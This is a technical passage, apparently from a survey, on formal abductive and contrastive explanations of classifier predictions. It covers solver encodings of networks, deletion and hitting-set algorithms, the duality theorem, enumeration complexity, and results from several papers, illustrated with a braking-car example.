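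Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit this layer because softmax never changes which score is highest. The constraints describe exact arithmetic with real numbers, while a computer rounds. The proof therefore applies to an idealized network, whose prediction could differ from the running program's when two scores are nearly equal.

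### Testing sufficiency with one solver call

With the network in clauses, the search for a counterexample becomes a single question to the solver: can all the constraints hold together if we fix the chosen features and assert a different output? For {f3, f4} in the scene (1,1,0,1), the question is whether

(the seven clauses) ∧ ¬f3 ∧ f4 ∧ ¬y

is satisfiable. It isn't, and the solver can find this without guessing. With f4 = 1 and f3 = 0, the clause h ∨ ¬f4 ∨ f3 forces h = 1. Then y ∨ ¬h forces y = 1, which contradicts ¬y. No scene with these two values leads to a different decision, so {f3, f4} is sufficient.

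If we fix only f4, the constraints are satisfiable, and the solver can return the slow car at an empty crosswalk again, now with h = 0 and y = 0.

The same test works for ReLU networks with more than two classes. Instead of ¬y, we assert that some other class has a score at least as high as the predicted one. In the network with scores A and B, the input (0.7, 0.2) gives A = 1.4 and B = 0.4. Fixing x₁ = 0.7 is sufficient, because x₂ never exceeds 0.5 and q stays positive. Fixing x₂ = 0.2 is not sufficient, because q outputs 0 when x₁ ≤ 0.2 and the scores are tied.

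### Removing features one at a time

The sufficiency test gives a simple way to find an explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues and most later papers use. Start with all features fixed. Go through them in some order, and test whether the set is still sufficient without the current feature. If it is, drop the feature for good. Otherwise keep it. For (1,1,0,1), two orders give two different results:

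| Call | Order f1, f2, f3, f4 | Order f4, f3, f2, f1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {f2, f3, f4} is sufficient, so drop f1 | {f1, f2, f3} is sufficient, so drop f4 |
| 2 | {f3, f4} is sufficient, so drop f2 | {f1, f2} is sufficient, so drop f3 |
| 3 | {f4} fails on (0,0,1,1), so keep f3 | {f1} is sufficient, so drop f2 |
| 4 | {f3} fails on (0,0,0,0), so keep f4 | the empty set fails on (0,0,0,0), so keep f1 |
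| Result | {f3, f4} | {f1} |

Each run takes four calls, one per feature. An image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls.

The result is always minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature only if the set fails without it. Later steps can only remove more features, which leaves fewer values fixed, so the final set would also fail without that feature.

But the result isn't always the smallest explanation, because the algorithm never restores a feature it has removed. In the first order, it removes f1 and f2 because the remaining features still guarantee braking, and {f3, f4} is then the only explanation left.

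To find the smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues use a different algorithm based on hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection. For (1,1,0,1), the algorithm starts with the empty set, and the solver returns the counterexample (0,0,0,0). This differs from the input in f1, f2 and f4, so every explanation must contain at least one of them. Suppose the algorithm tries {f4} next and the solver returns (0,0,1,1). This differs from the input in f1, f2 and f3, so every explanation must also contain at least one of those. The set {f1} hits both sets, and the solver finds no counterexample to it, so it is an explanation. No smaller explanation exists, because the algorithm always tries a smallest hitting set. This example took three solver calls, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

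### The 2019 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features each, using networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. With a MILP solver, the deletion algorithm averaged less than a second per explanation on every dataset. The explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% to 86.7% across datasets. Smallest explanations were much harder to compute, and for three of the datasets the solver could not explain all the cases within the 30-minute limit. On the other datasets, the smallest explanations were often only modestly shorter. For example, on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, the average fell from 5.15 features to 4.86.

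One dataset contained the congressional votes. For one Republican, the smallest explanations under the Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues fixed nine of the 16 votes, while four separately trained networks gave explanations of three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalize better, but the lengths alone can't show this, since a short explanation only means that the other votes can't change the label. The four networks also gave different explanations for the same person, which shows that an explanation describes one particular network.

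Predictions on images were much harder to explain. Networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons learned to tell two handwritten digits apart in the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels. Finding one explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and the explanation kept 64% of the pixels, or about 500. No search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour.

The order of removal visibly affected the explanations of these images. Removing pixels from the top left to the bottom right discarded the upper part of the digit and kept the lower part. The resulting explanation is correct but, as Ignatiev and colleagues admit, gives a reader little idea of why the image got its label. They also tried starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, and got different explanations of the same prediction. The guarantee is equally strong for all of them and covers the whole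 input domain, so every open pixel can take any grey value.

### Faster tests over the whole domain

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to make the tests faster while keeping this guarantee. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits a feature's range into two halves and tests each half separately. A set of features is sufficient for the full range exactly when it passes in both halves, so a failure in either half is enough to keep the feature. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds. In the paper's example, a neuron's sum is −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, so the sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. In the upper half of x₂'s range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the sum is never negative, so the neuron no longer needs a yes-or-no variable.

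Slicing k features produces 2ᵏ cases, so Queiroz and colleagues slice at most three, which they choose at random. They tested networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 neurons on five datasets. Slicing never helped with two layers. With four layers and three slices, the total time fell by 40% on a heart-disease dataset and by 37% on one called Australian, but rose by 19% and 35% on two others. The number of yes-or-no variables removed doesn't fully explain these differences. The time fell most for the heart-disease networks, although slicing removed under 5% of their variables, compared with 23% for Australian.

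In their unsliced runs, computation time also rose steeply with depth. On the Australian dataset, which has just 14 features, the total time was 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Doubling the number of hidden neurons from 32 to 64 made the computation about 190 times slower. A 40% saving is too small to offset the time added by even one more layer.

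Gomes and colleagues try to avoid calling the solver. Before each test, they compute the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, given the fixed features and the ranges of the open ones. Suppose we test whether x₂ can be dropped for the input (0.7, 0.2) in the network with scores A and B. With x₁ fixed at 0.7, p lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and q between 0.2 and 0.5. This puts A between 1.1 and 1.7, and B between 0.4 and 1.0. A is always higher than B, so x₂ can be dropped without calling the solver.

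The intervals are often wider than the true ranges because the method treats p and q as if they could vary independently. When the intervals for A and B overlap, the result is inconclusive and the solver has to decide. Even then, the intervals tighten the bounds in the encoding and remove some yes-or-no variables.

| Dataset and network | Cases explained | Total time, 2019 method | Total time with intervals |
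|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 21 | 17 s | 32 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 12 neurons | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |

For the last network, the average time per image fell from about 459 to 126 seconds. The method saves time on the harder networks but slows down some of the easier ones, where computing the intervals takes longer than the solver calls it avoids.

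The paper also reports that the time spent in the solver on this network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. I would rely on the total times instead, because 0.13 seconds seems too low. Intervals can only show that a feature may be dropped, so every pixel that stays in an explanation still needs a solver call, and 0.13 seconds for 20 images leaves less than 7 milliseconds per image for all of those calls.

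Slicing and interval propagation both return exactly the explanation that the plain deletion algorithm would find, so they save time without making explanations shorter.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, explain networks whose neurons exchange all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. The guarantee covers every possible black-and-white input. The choice of encoding greatly affected the running time. Their purely logical encoding lists every set of active inputs large enough to make a neuron fire, which counters avoid. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that recognize three digits, it took 6 to 11 hours per explanation, while a solver that can add whole numbers took three to eight minutes. The explanations had 98 to 214 pixels on average. For networks with 32 to 128 hidden neurons that recognize all ten digits, the times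 ranged from 16 minutes to an hour and the explanations from 280 to 437 pixels. Of these, the network with 128 hidden neurons was the fastest to explain, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

Marques-Silva's 2026 claim that plain abductive explanations of neural networks have seen no observable improvement since 2019 is too strong about speed but right about network size. Gomes and colleagues reran the 2019 method on their own networks, and their method was up to nine times faster with the same guarantee. But the networks in 2019 had up to 20 hidden neurons, and the whole-domain results since then are for networks with tens of neurons, or 128 in one special case. None of these methods works on networks close to the size of an image classifier such as ResNet50.

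### Larger networks, but only near the input

The guarantee for the larger networks in this literature is weaker because it covers only an ε-neighbourhood, in which each open pixel may move a small distance from its original value. The results below are therefore not evidence against Marques-Silva's remark about plain explanations.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network before testing whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs an interval for each class that is certain to contain the original score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

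If the test fails, the merging may be the cause, so the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature stays. If it doesn't, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In a toy example from the paper, fixing only the third of three features is sufficient in the original network. With all three hidden neurons merged, the intervals for the two classes are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the test is inconclusive. With only two neurons merged, the intervals are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the feature set passes.

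| Dataset | Time, original network | Time with merging | Features left at the time limit, original network | Features left at the time limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. The smaller sets in the last column reflect faster progress, because both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end.

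Bassan and colleagues also tested the output of two sampling-based tools, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images per dataset. Of the sets from Anchors, 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on the traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. A set that fails near the input also fails over the whole domain, so testing over the whole domain could not raise these figures. The results agree with the earlier finding that Anchors overestimates its precision, though neither tool guarantees sufficiency without exception.

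*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes many features at once. Features that can each be removed alone can't always be removed together. In the scene (1,1,0,1), removing any one of the four features leaves a sufficient set, but removing f1, f2 and f3 together leaves only {f4}, and the car may not brake. To avoid this, FAME computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class could catch up with the predicted class. The bound is a sum with one term per removed feature. If the total for every rival stays within the predicted class's lead over it, all of those features can be removed together.

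In an example from the paper, the predicted class leads two rival classes by 10 and 20. Freeing feature 1 can reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, feature 2 by 7 and 4, and feature 3 by 3 and 3. FAME first frees the feature whose largest reduction, as a share of the lead, is smallest. It therefore frees feature 3 and then feature 1, for a total reduction of 5 and 11. Feature 2 stays fixed because freeing it would raise the first total to 12, more than the lead of 10. After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds under the assumption that only a limited number of further features can change, which often lets it free more.

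The resulting set is always sufficient within the neighbourhood, but it is minimal only relative to these approximate bounds. To make it truly minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues pass it to VERIX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact solver. They compared this combination with VERIX+ alone:

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
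| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

The third row is an exception to the paper's claim that its explanations are consistently smaller. Both tools return minimal sets there, and which set is smaller depends on the order in which the tools remove features, as it did for the braking car. These networks are also still small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the convolutional ones have two small convolutional layers followed by 20 neurons. Pixel values could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs.

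Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that classifies CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. With changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, a single round of FAME removed between five and six pixels from the explanation on average, and repeated rounds removed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. For the full procedure, which adds a final check of the remaining pixels, the paper gives an average of 241. An extra step that can only remove more pixels shouldn't lower the number, so the two averages may cover different images. By these figures, the explanation still contains about 550 or 780 of the 1,024 pixels, even though the others may change by less than 1%. FAME can produce explanations with formal guarantees for a network of this kind, but they are far too long for a person to read.

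### Formulas fitted to observed behaviour

Another way to get a logical formula is to fit one to the network's observed behavior. Logic Explained Networks work with concepts that people can name, such as "pedestrian". The method uses a threshold to round each concept's score to 0 or 1, lists the observed combinations in a truth table with the network's outputs, and derives a formula from the rows. It is fast and often produces a short formula.

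As with Cooper and Amgoud's dataset check, nothing is guaranteed for combinations that never came up. Suppose that in our recorded trips, whenever the car drove fast near a crosswalk, there was also a pedestrian or a red light. The formula f1 ∨ f2 then matches every row of the table. Under this formula, "no pedestrian and no red light" is enough to explain why the car did not brake in the scene (0,0,1,1). But the network would brake in (0,0,0,1), which also has no pedestrian or red light, so the correct explanation also includes the low speed.

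In this example, the formula agrees with the network on all the data but still gives an insufficient explanation. Rounding can cause errors even when every combination is in the table. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 may both become 1, but the network receives the original scores and may treat them differently. We could use a solver to check the fitted formula against the network, but this would require the exact encoding that the method was meant to avoid.

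### Explanations that are regions

As with the platelet count, an explanation that fixes a number at its exact value is very narrow. For the input (0.7, 0.2) in the network with scores A and B, the abductive explanation is x₁ = 0.7. This explanation is correct but doesn't cover an input with x₁ = 0.69. The network chooses A whenever x₁ > x₂, so a region of the input space would be a more informative explanation.

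SpEXplAIn, a tool from 2025, finds such regions by interpolation. If two sets of constraints contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement about their shared variables that follows from the first set and contradicts the second. Here, the first set is the input, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The second contains the encoded network, the ranges of the inputs and the assertion that B scores at least as high as A. The statement x₁ > x₂ is an interpolant because it is true of the input and rules out any other label. So is x₁ > 0.5, since x₂ never exceeds 0.5. Both cover far more inputs than x₁ = 0.7 and still guarantee that the network predicts A.

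The SpEXplAIn paper reports that the tool's explanations are more meaningful than those of existing tools. That is easy to believe in this example, but for a network with hundreds of inputs, a region may be a long combination of inequalities, and a reader might find a list of fixed features easier to use.

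## Enumerating every explanation of a prediction

Each run of the deletion algorithm returns only one abductive explanation. For the scene (1,1,0,1), the two orders in the previous section gave {f3, f4} and {f1} but missed {f2}. Running the algorithm with every order would produce all three, because it returns a given explanation if it tries deleting all the other features first. But four features have 24 orders, and 20 features have more than two quintillion. A better method also looks for the features that would have to change for the prediction to be different.

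### Contrastive explanations

A set of features Y can change the prediction κ(v) if

there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. The car fails to brake only if there is no pedestrian and no red light, and if it is also either driving slowly or away from a crosswalk. The scene (1,1,0,1) therefore has two contrastive explanations:

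- {f1, f2, f3}, because the car does not brake in (0,0,1,1)
- {f1, f2, f4}, because the car does not brake in (0,0,0,0)

The set {f1, f2} can't change the prediction, since the car also brakes in (0,0,0,1), where it is driving too fast near a crosswalk.

With binary features, every feature in a contrastive explanation has to flip. If one of them kept its value in the altered scene, the others would be enough to change the prediction, and the set would not be minimal. Each contrastive explanation therefore describes exactly one altered scene.

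Ignatiev and colleagues introduced this definition in their 2020 paper to answer "why not?" questions, such as "Why didn't I get the loan?". Their main result is that the abductive and contrastive explanations of a prediction determine each other.

### Why each kind determines the other

The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof relies on the fact that a set X of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside X can't change the prediction. Both conditions mean that no input agrees with v on X and gets a different label.

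Suppose X is sufficient and Y is a contrastive explanation. If they shared no feature, all of Y would lie outside X, so changing features outside X could change the prediction, contradicting the sufficiency of X. X therefore hits every contrastive explanation.

Now suppose X is not sufficient. Then changing the values of some minimal set of features outside X can change the prediction. This set is a contrastive explanation, and it shares no features with X.

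So the sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Conversely, changing the features in a set Y can change the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, that is, when every abductive explanation has at least one feature in Y. The contrastive explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

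For the car, a set that hits both {f1, f2, f3} and {f1, f2, f4} must contain f1, or f2, or both f3 and f4. The minimal hitting sets are {f1}, {f2} and {f3, f4}, which are the three abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits all three of these must contain f1, f2 and at least one of f3 and f4.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faulty systems. They combine the constraints that describe the classifier, a requirement that the label differ from the predicted one, and one statement for each feature value, such as f1 = 1. These can't all be true. A minimal group of feature statements that still produces the contradiction is an abductive explanation, and a minimal group whose removal resolves it is a contrastive explanation. Researchers already had algorithms for listing both kinds of groups, so Ignatiev and colleagues could adapt them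 with few changes.

If a prediction has only one abductive explanation, each feature in that explanation is a contrastive explanation by itself. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has an example where the only abductive explanation is {2, 3} and the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}.

This special case exposes a mistake in the 2020 paper. One of its examples is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for everything else. For a short, new item by a known author, the paper gives "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. If it were the only one, turning the item into a follow-up would change the prediction, but the tree still predicts "reads" because the author is known. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, where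 "thread" records whether an item is new or a follow-up. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}, so the paper missed "short and by a known author".

The theorem applies to changes that switch the prediction to any other label. Someone may instead want to know how to get one particular label, such as "approve" rather than "refer to a manager". The minimal changes that lead to that label are also useful, but their minimal hitting sets guarantee only that the prediction won't be "approve", which is weaker than guaranteeing that it stays the same.

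The proof does not use the classifier's inner workings. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) proves the same result for finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. The features are the positions in the string. One automaton in the paper rejects "accc". It would accept the string if the first letter were b, or if the second and fourth letters changed to give "abcd". Keeping the first letter and either the second or the fourth therefore guarantees rejection.

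### The enumeration loop

We could list all contrastive explanations first and then compute their minimal hitting sets, but there are faster algorithms that find both kinds together. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, describe one based on MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal sets of contradictory constraints. It keeps a list of abductive explanations and a list of contrastive ones. Both start empty, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

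1. Find a minimal hitting set Y of the abductive explanations found so far that is not yet on the contrastive list. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether changing the features in Y can change the prediction.
3. If it can, add Y to the contrastive list.
4. If it can't, the features outside Y are sufficient. Shrink them to an abductive explanation with the deletion algorithm and add it to the abductive list.

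Here is a run for (1,1,0,1), in which the deletion algorithm tries to remove the features in the order f1, f2, f3, f4:

| Round | Abductive explanations so far | Y | Can changing Y prevent braking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty set | no | {f1, f2, f3, f4} shrinks to {f3, f4} |
| 2 | {f3, f4} | {f3} | no | {f1, f2, f4} shrinks to {f2} |
| 3 | {f3, f4}, {f2} | {f2, f3} | no | {f1, f4} shrinks to {f1} |
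| 4 | all three | {f1, f2, f3} | yes, in (0,0,1,1) | new contrastive explanation |
| 5 | all three | {f1, f2, f4} | yes, in (0,0,0,0) | new contrastive explanation |
| 6 | all three | none left | | stop |

All three abductive explanations appear before the first contrastive one, whichever hitting sets the algorithm picks. In a minimal hitting set, each feature hits some set in the collection that the others miss, since otherwise we could remove it. A contrastive explanation with k features can therefore appear only after the algorithm has found at least k abductive explanations, and here k is 3. Yu and colleagues also report that the algorithm usually finds many abductive explanations before the first contrastive one.

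The lists are correct. In step 3, Y is minimal, because if a smaller part of Y could change the prediction, that part would hit every abductive explanation, including those found so far, and Y would not be a minimal hitting set of them. In step 4, the new abductive explanation can't be a repeat, because it shares no feature with Y, while every earlier one does.

The algorithm also can't stop too early. Suppose it stops while an abductive explanation X is missing. No abductive explanation contains another, so every one already listed has a feature outside X. The features outside X therefore hit every listed abductive explanation, so they contain a minimal hitting set of that list. Since the algorithm has stopped, this set is already on the contrastive list. But X doesn't hit this set, which contradicts the theorem.

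A solver can also handle step 1. Let cᵢ be true when feature i is in Y. Each abductive explanation adds a clause that requires at least one of its features to be in Y, and each contrastive explanation adds a clause that forbids choosing all of its features again. By round 6, the clauses are

(c3 ∨ c4) ∧ c2 ∧ c1 ∧ (¬c1 ∨ ¬c2 ∨ ¬c3) ∧ (¬c1 ∨ ¬c2 ∨ ¬c4).

With c1 and c2 true, the last two clauses make c3 and c4 false, which contradicts the first clause. No hitting set is left, so the algorithm stops.

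This run needs 14 sufficiency tests, five for the sets Y and nine for shrinking. That is only two fewer than checking all 16 subsets of the features, but the difference grows with the number of features.

Ignatiev and colleagues use a version with the two roles swapped. It computes minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations found so far and tests whether each is sufficient. It resembles the search for a smallest explanation in the previous section but continues after the first success. They used it to list all explanations for every case in six datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and had 50 trees per class.

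| Dataset | Cases | Abductive explanations per case | Contrastive explanations per case | Solver calls per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 s |
| Spam | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 s |
| Income | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 s |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 s |
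| German credit | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 s |

The paper's summary gives average times of up to "a couple of seconds", which does not account for the German credit data, where the slowest case took 193 seconds and the largest number of calls was 7,829. Still, complete enumeration was practical for all of these models. The contrastive explanations were shorter, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features across the datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that this may make them easier for people to interpret, but they didn't test this with users.

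These results don't carry over directly to neural networks. For the 2019 networks that recognized handwritten digits, computing one abductive explanation took about 53 seconds, so a thousand would take about 15 hours even if the search for hitting sets took no time.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) runs the same kind of loop over human-named concepts. Instead of calling a solver, it tests each set by erasing some of the concepts from the image and running the network once. This test requires monotonicity, which failed for the photograph whose label changed from "ladybug" to "eft" when more pixels became visible. Without monotonicity, the proof above does not apply, and the loop may stop before finding every explanation.

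### How many explanations there can be

Consider a single threshold neuron with 21 inputs that outputs 1 when at least 11 of them are 1. Suppose all 21 inputs are 1. If we fix k of them and set the others to 0, the neuron receives exactly k ones. A set of inputs is therefore sufficient exactly when it has at least 11 members, and the abductive explanations are all the sets of exactly 11. Their number is

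21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

Changing the output requires flipping at least 11 inputs, so the same 352,716 sets are also the contrastive explanations. The enumeration loop would have to find all 705,432 explanations of both kinds before it could stop.

This is the largest number of abductive explanations that any prediction with 21 binary features can have. No abductive explanation contains another, and Sperner's theorem (1928) limits such a collection of subsets of 21 elements to 352,716 members. So even a single neuron with equal weights can reach the worst case.

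A majority neuron with 41 inputs has about 269 billion explanations. At one millisecond each, listing them would take more than eight years, compared with about six minutes for 21 inputs. For a neuron that needs half of 784 pixels to be on, the number of explanations has 235 digits. A faster solver or better encoding can't make such a list feasible, because writing it down would still take too long.

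The majority neuron also shows that a simple prediction can have many explanations. The phrase "any 11 of the 21 inputs" describes all 352,716 sets, while reading them at ten seconds each would take about 41 days.

Sometimes one kind of explanation gives a much shorter list than the other. Suppose a classifier has 20 features in ten pairs and returns 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. If all features are 1, the only way to change the output is to set both features of some pair to 0, so there are ten contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation picks one feature from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A reader would learn more from the ten pairs, but the loop has to complete both lists before it stops, even if we only want the short one.

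Real predictions may have far fewer explanations than the worst case allows. The spam classifier used ten features, so a prediction could have up to 252 abductive explanations, but the average was 8.1. It is less clear whether the worst case is typical for images, because neighbouring pixels often carry similar information and could replace each other in many explanations.

### When enumeration is efficient

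Since the list itself can be exponentially long, we can't require an algorithm to finish quickly. We can still ask how long it takes relative to the size of the model and the number of explanations. Researchers use three standards, where "polynomial" means that the time grows like a fixed power of some quantity, such as its square or cube:

- **Output-polynomial time:** the total time is polynomial in the size of the model plus the number of explanations.
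- **Incremental polynomial time:** the time for the first k explanations is polynomial in the size of the model plus k, so the wait for the next one may grow as the list does.
- **Polynomial delay:** the wait for the next explanation is polynomial in the size of the model alone, however many the algorithm has already found.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove polynomial delay for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The braking rule is linear, since the car brakes exactly when

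2f1 + 2f2 − f3 + f4 > 0.

For (1,1,0,1), this sum is 5. Changing either f1 or f2 lowers it by 2, and changing either f3 or f4 lowers it by 1. If all four change, the sum falls to −1. Fixing a feature prevents the loss from changing it, so a set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the losses it prevents add up to more than 1.

The algorithm goes through the features from the largest loss to the smallest and either takes or skips each one. It skips a feature only if the remaining ones can still bring the total above 1. Taking f1 gives {f1}. Going back and skipping f1 gives {f2}, and skipping both gives {f3, f4}. Skipping f3 as well would leave only f4, which is not enough, so the search ends. Every branch the algorithm enters contains an explanation, so it always reaches the next one quickly. Each explanation is minimal because the last feature taken prevents the smallest loss in the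 set, so if the set fails without that feature, it also fails without any one of the others.

The method also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Shih and colleagues' earlier method could take exponential time to find even one explanation for such a classifier. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that the same approach can list contrastive explanations.

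The majority neuron is linear too, so this algorithm can list its explanations with polynomial delay, but there are still 352,716 of them. Polynomial delay helps someone who wants the next explanation quickly and may stop at any point.

In a decision tree, the contrastive explanations are easy to list. Each leaf with a different label gives the set of features that would have to change for the input to reach it, and the minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations, so there can't be more of them than leaves. The reading example had two "skips" leaves, which gave {length} and {thread, author}. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of this list, and a known algorithm finds them in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Whether an output-polynomial algorithm for minimal hitting sets exists is a long-standing open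 question.

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, study a more compact way to represent a classifier. A decision-DNNF circuit combines tests of the form "if this feature is 1, continue here, otherwise there" with "and" gates whose branches have no features in common. One abductive explanation takes polynomial time to find in such a circuit. They prove that it is also possible to list all prime implicants of the circuit's function in incremental polynomial time. But if an output-polynomial algorithm could list only the prime implicants that fit a given input, which are the abductive explanations when the circuit returns 1, it would also settle the open question about hitting sets. This already holds for decision trees.

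Listing the explanations of one prediction is harder than listing all prime implicants, even though the list is shorter. The algorithm for all prime implicants builds on the lists for smaller parts of the circuit, and it does little unnecessary work because a part's list is never longer than the whole circuit's. This isn't true for the explanations of one prediction. De Colnet and Marquis give an example in which part of a circuit has two explanations for an input and the whole circuit has only one. We could list all prime implicants and discard those that don't fit the input, but this may waste an enormous amount of time, because there can be on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants for n features, which is more than the number of possible inputs.

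De Colnet and Marquis's result is weaker evidence of difficulty than a proof of NP-hardness, because there is a quasi-polynomial algorithm for hitting sets, and they say a stronger result would be valuable. For neural networks, enumeration is certainly hard in the worst case, because finding even one abductive explanation is hard.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats several kinds of explanation as the single problem of finding a minimal set of features whose value under some function reaches a threshold. Its results are about finding one explanation rather than listing all of them. The paper distinguishes local explanations of one prediction from global explanations of the classifier's average behaviour. The global measure of sufficiency is the probability that two random inputs with the same values on the chosen features get the same label.

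The difference matters because a local probability can fall when we add a feature, as it did from 7/8 to 3/4 when we fixed f3 = 1 as well as f4 = 1. The global measure also counts the scenes with f3 = 0, where the car always brakes near a crosswalk. Among scenes with f4 = 1, two random scenes get the same label with probability (7/8)² + (1/8)² ≈ 0.78. If the two scenes must also agree on f3, the probability rises to about 0.81. The paper proves that the global measure never falls when we add features, so removing features one at a time gives a minimal set. When the distribution is a dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a minimal local explanation with a probability threshold is NP-hard even for decision trees.

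Listing all the global explanations is also unrealistic. There is only one minimal global explanation if the guarantee allows no exceptions, but with a lower threshold, the number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, the same rate as for the majority neuron.

### Relevant and necessary features

We can learn a lot about the full list of explanations without producing it. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree that recommends films. For one film, the abductive explanations are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, so duration is necessary, rating and year are relevant but not necessary, and genre is irrelevant.

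For the braking scene (1,1,0,1), all four features are relevant and none is necessary. For (0,0,1,0), where the car does not brake, the explanations are {f1, f2, f3} and {f1, f2, f4}, so the absence of a pedestrian and the absence of a red light are both necessary.

Necessary features are easy to find. A feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient, which means that changing it alone can change the prediction. With binary features, we flip each one in turn and run the classifier. This takes one run per feature and needs no solver or encoding, so unlike full enumeration, it is feasible for large neural networks. If a feature has more than two values, we have to try every other value, so an image with 784 pixels and 16 grey levels would take 11,760 runs. For a feature with a continuous range, we would need a solver.

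Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on images of this size to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, many pixels at the edge of the image were contrastive explanations by themselves, so changing any one of them could make the classifier classify the image as fake. The generated images sometimes had a few grey pixels near the edge, which real ones rarely have, and the classifier relied on these pixels. SHAP had also marked edge pixels as important, but its scores didn't show that changing just one could change the prediction.

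Features can be important even when none of them is necessary. When all 21 inputs are 1, the majority neuron has no necessary features, because changing any one input doesn't alter its output.

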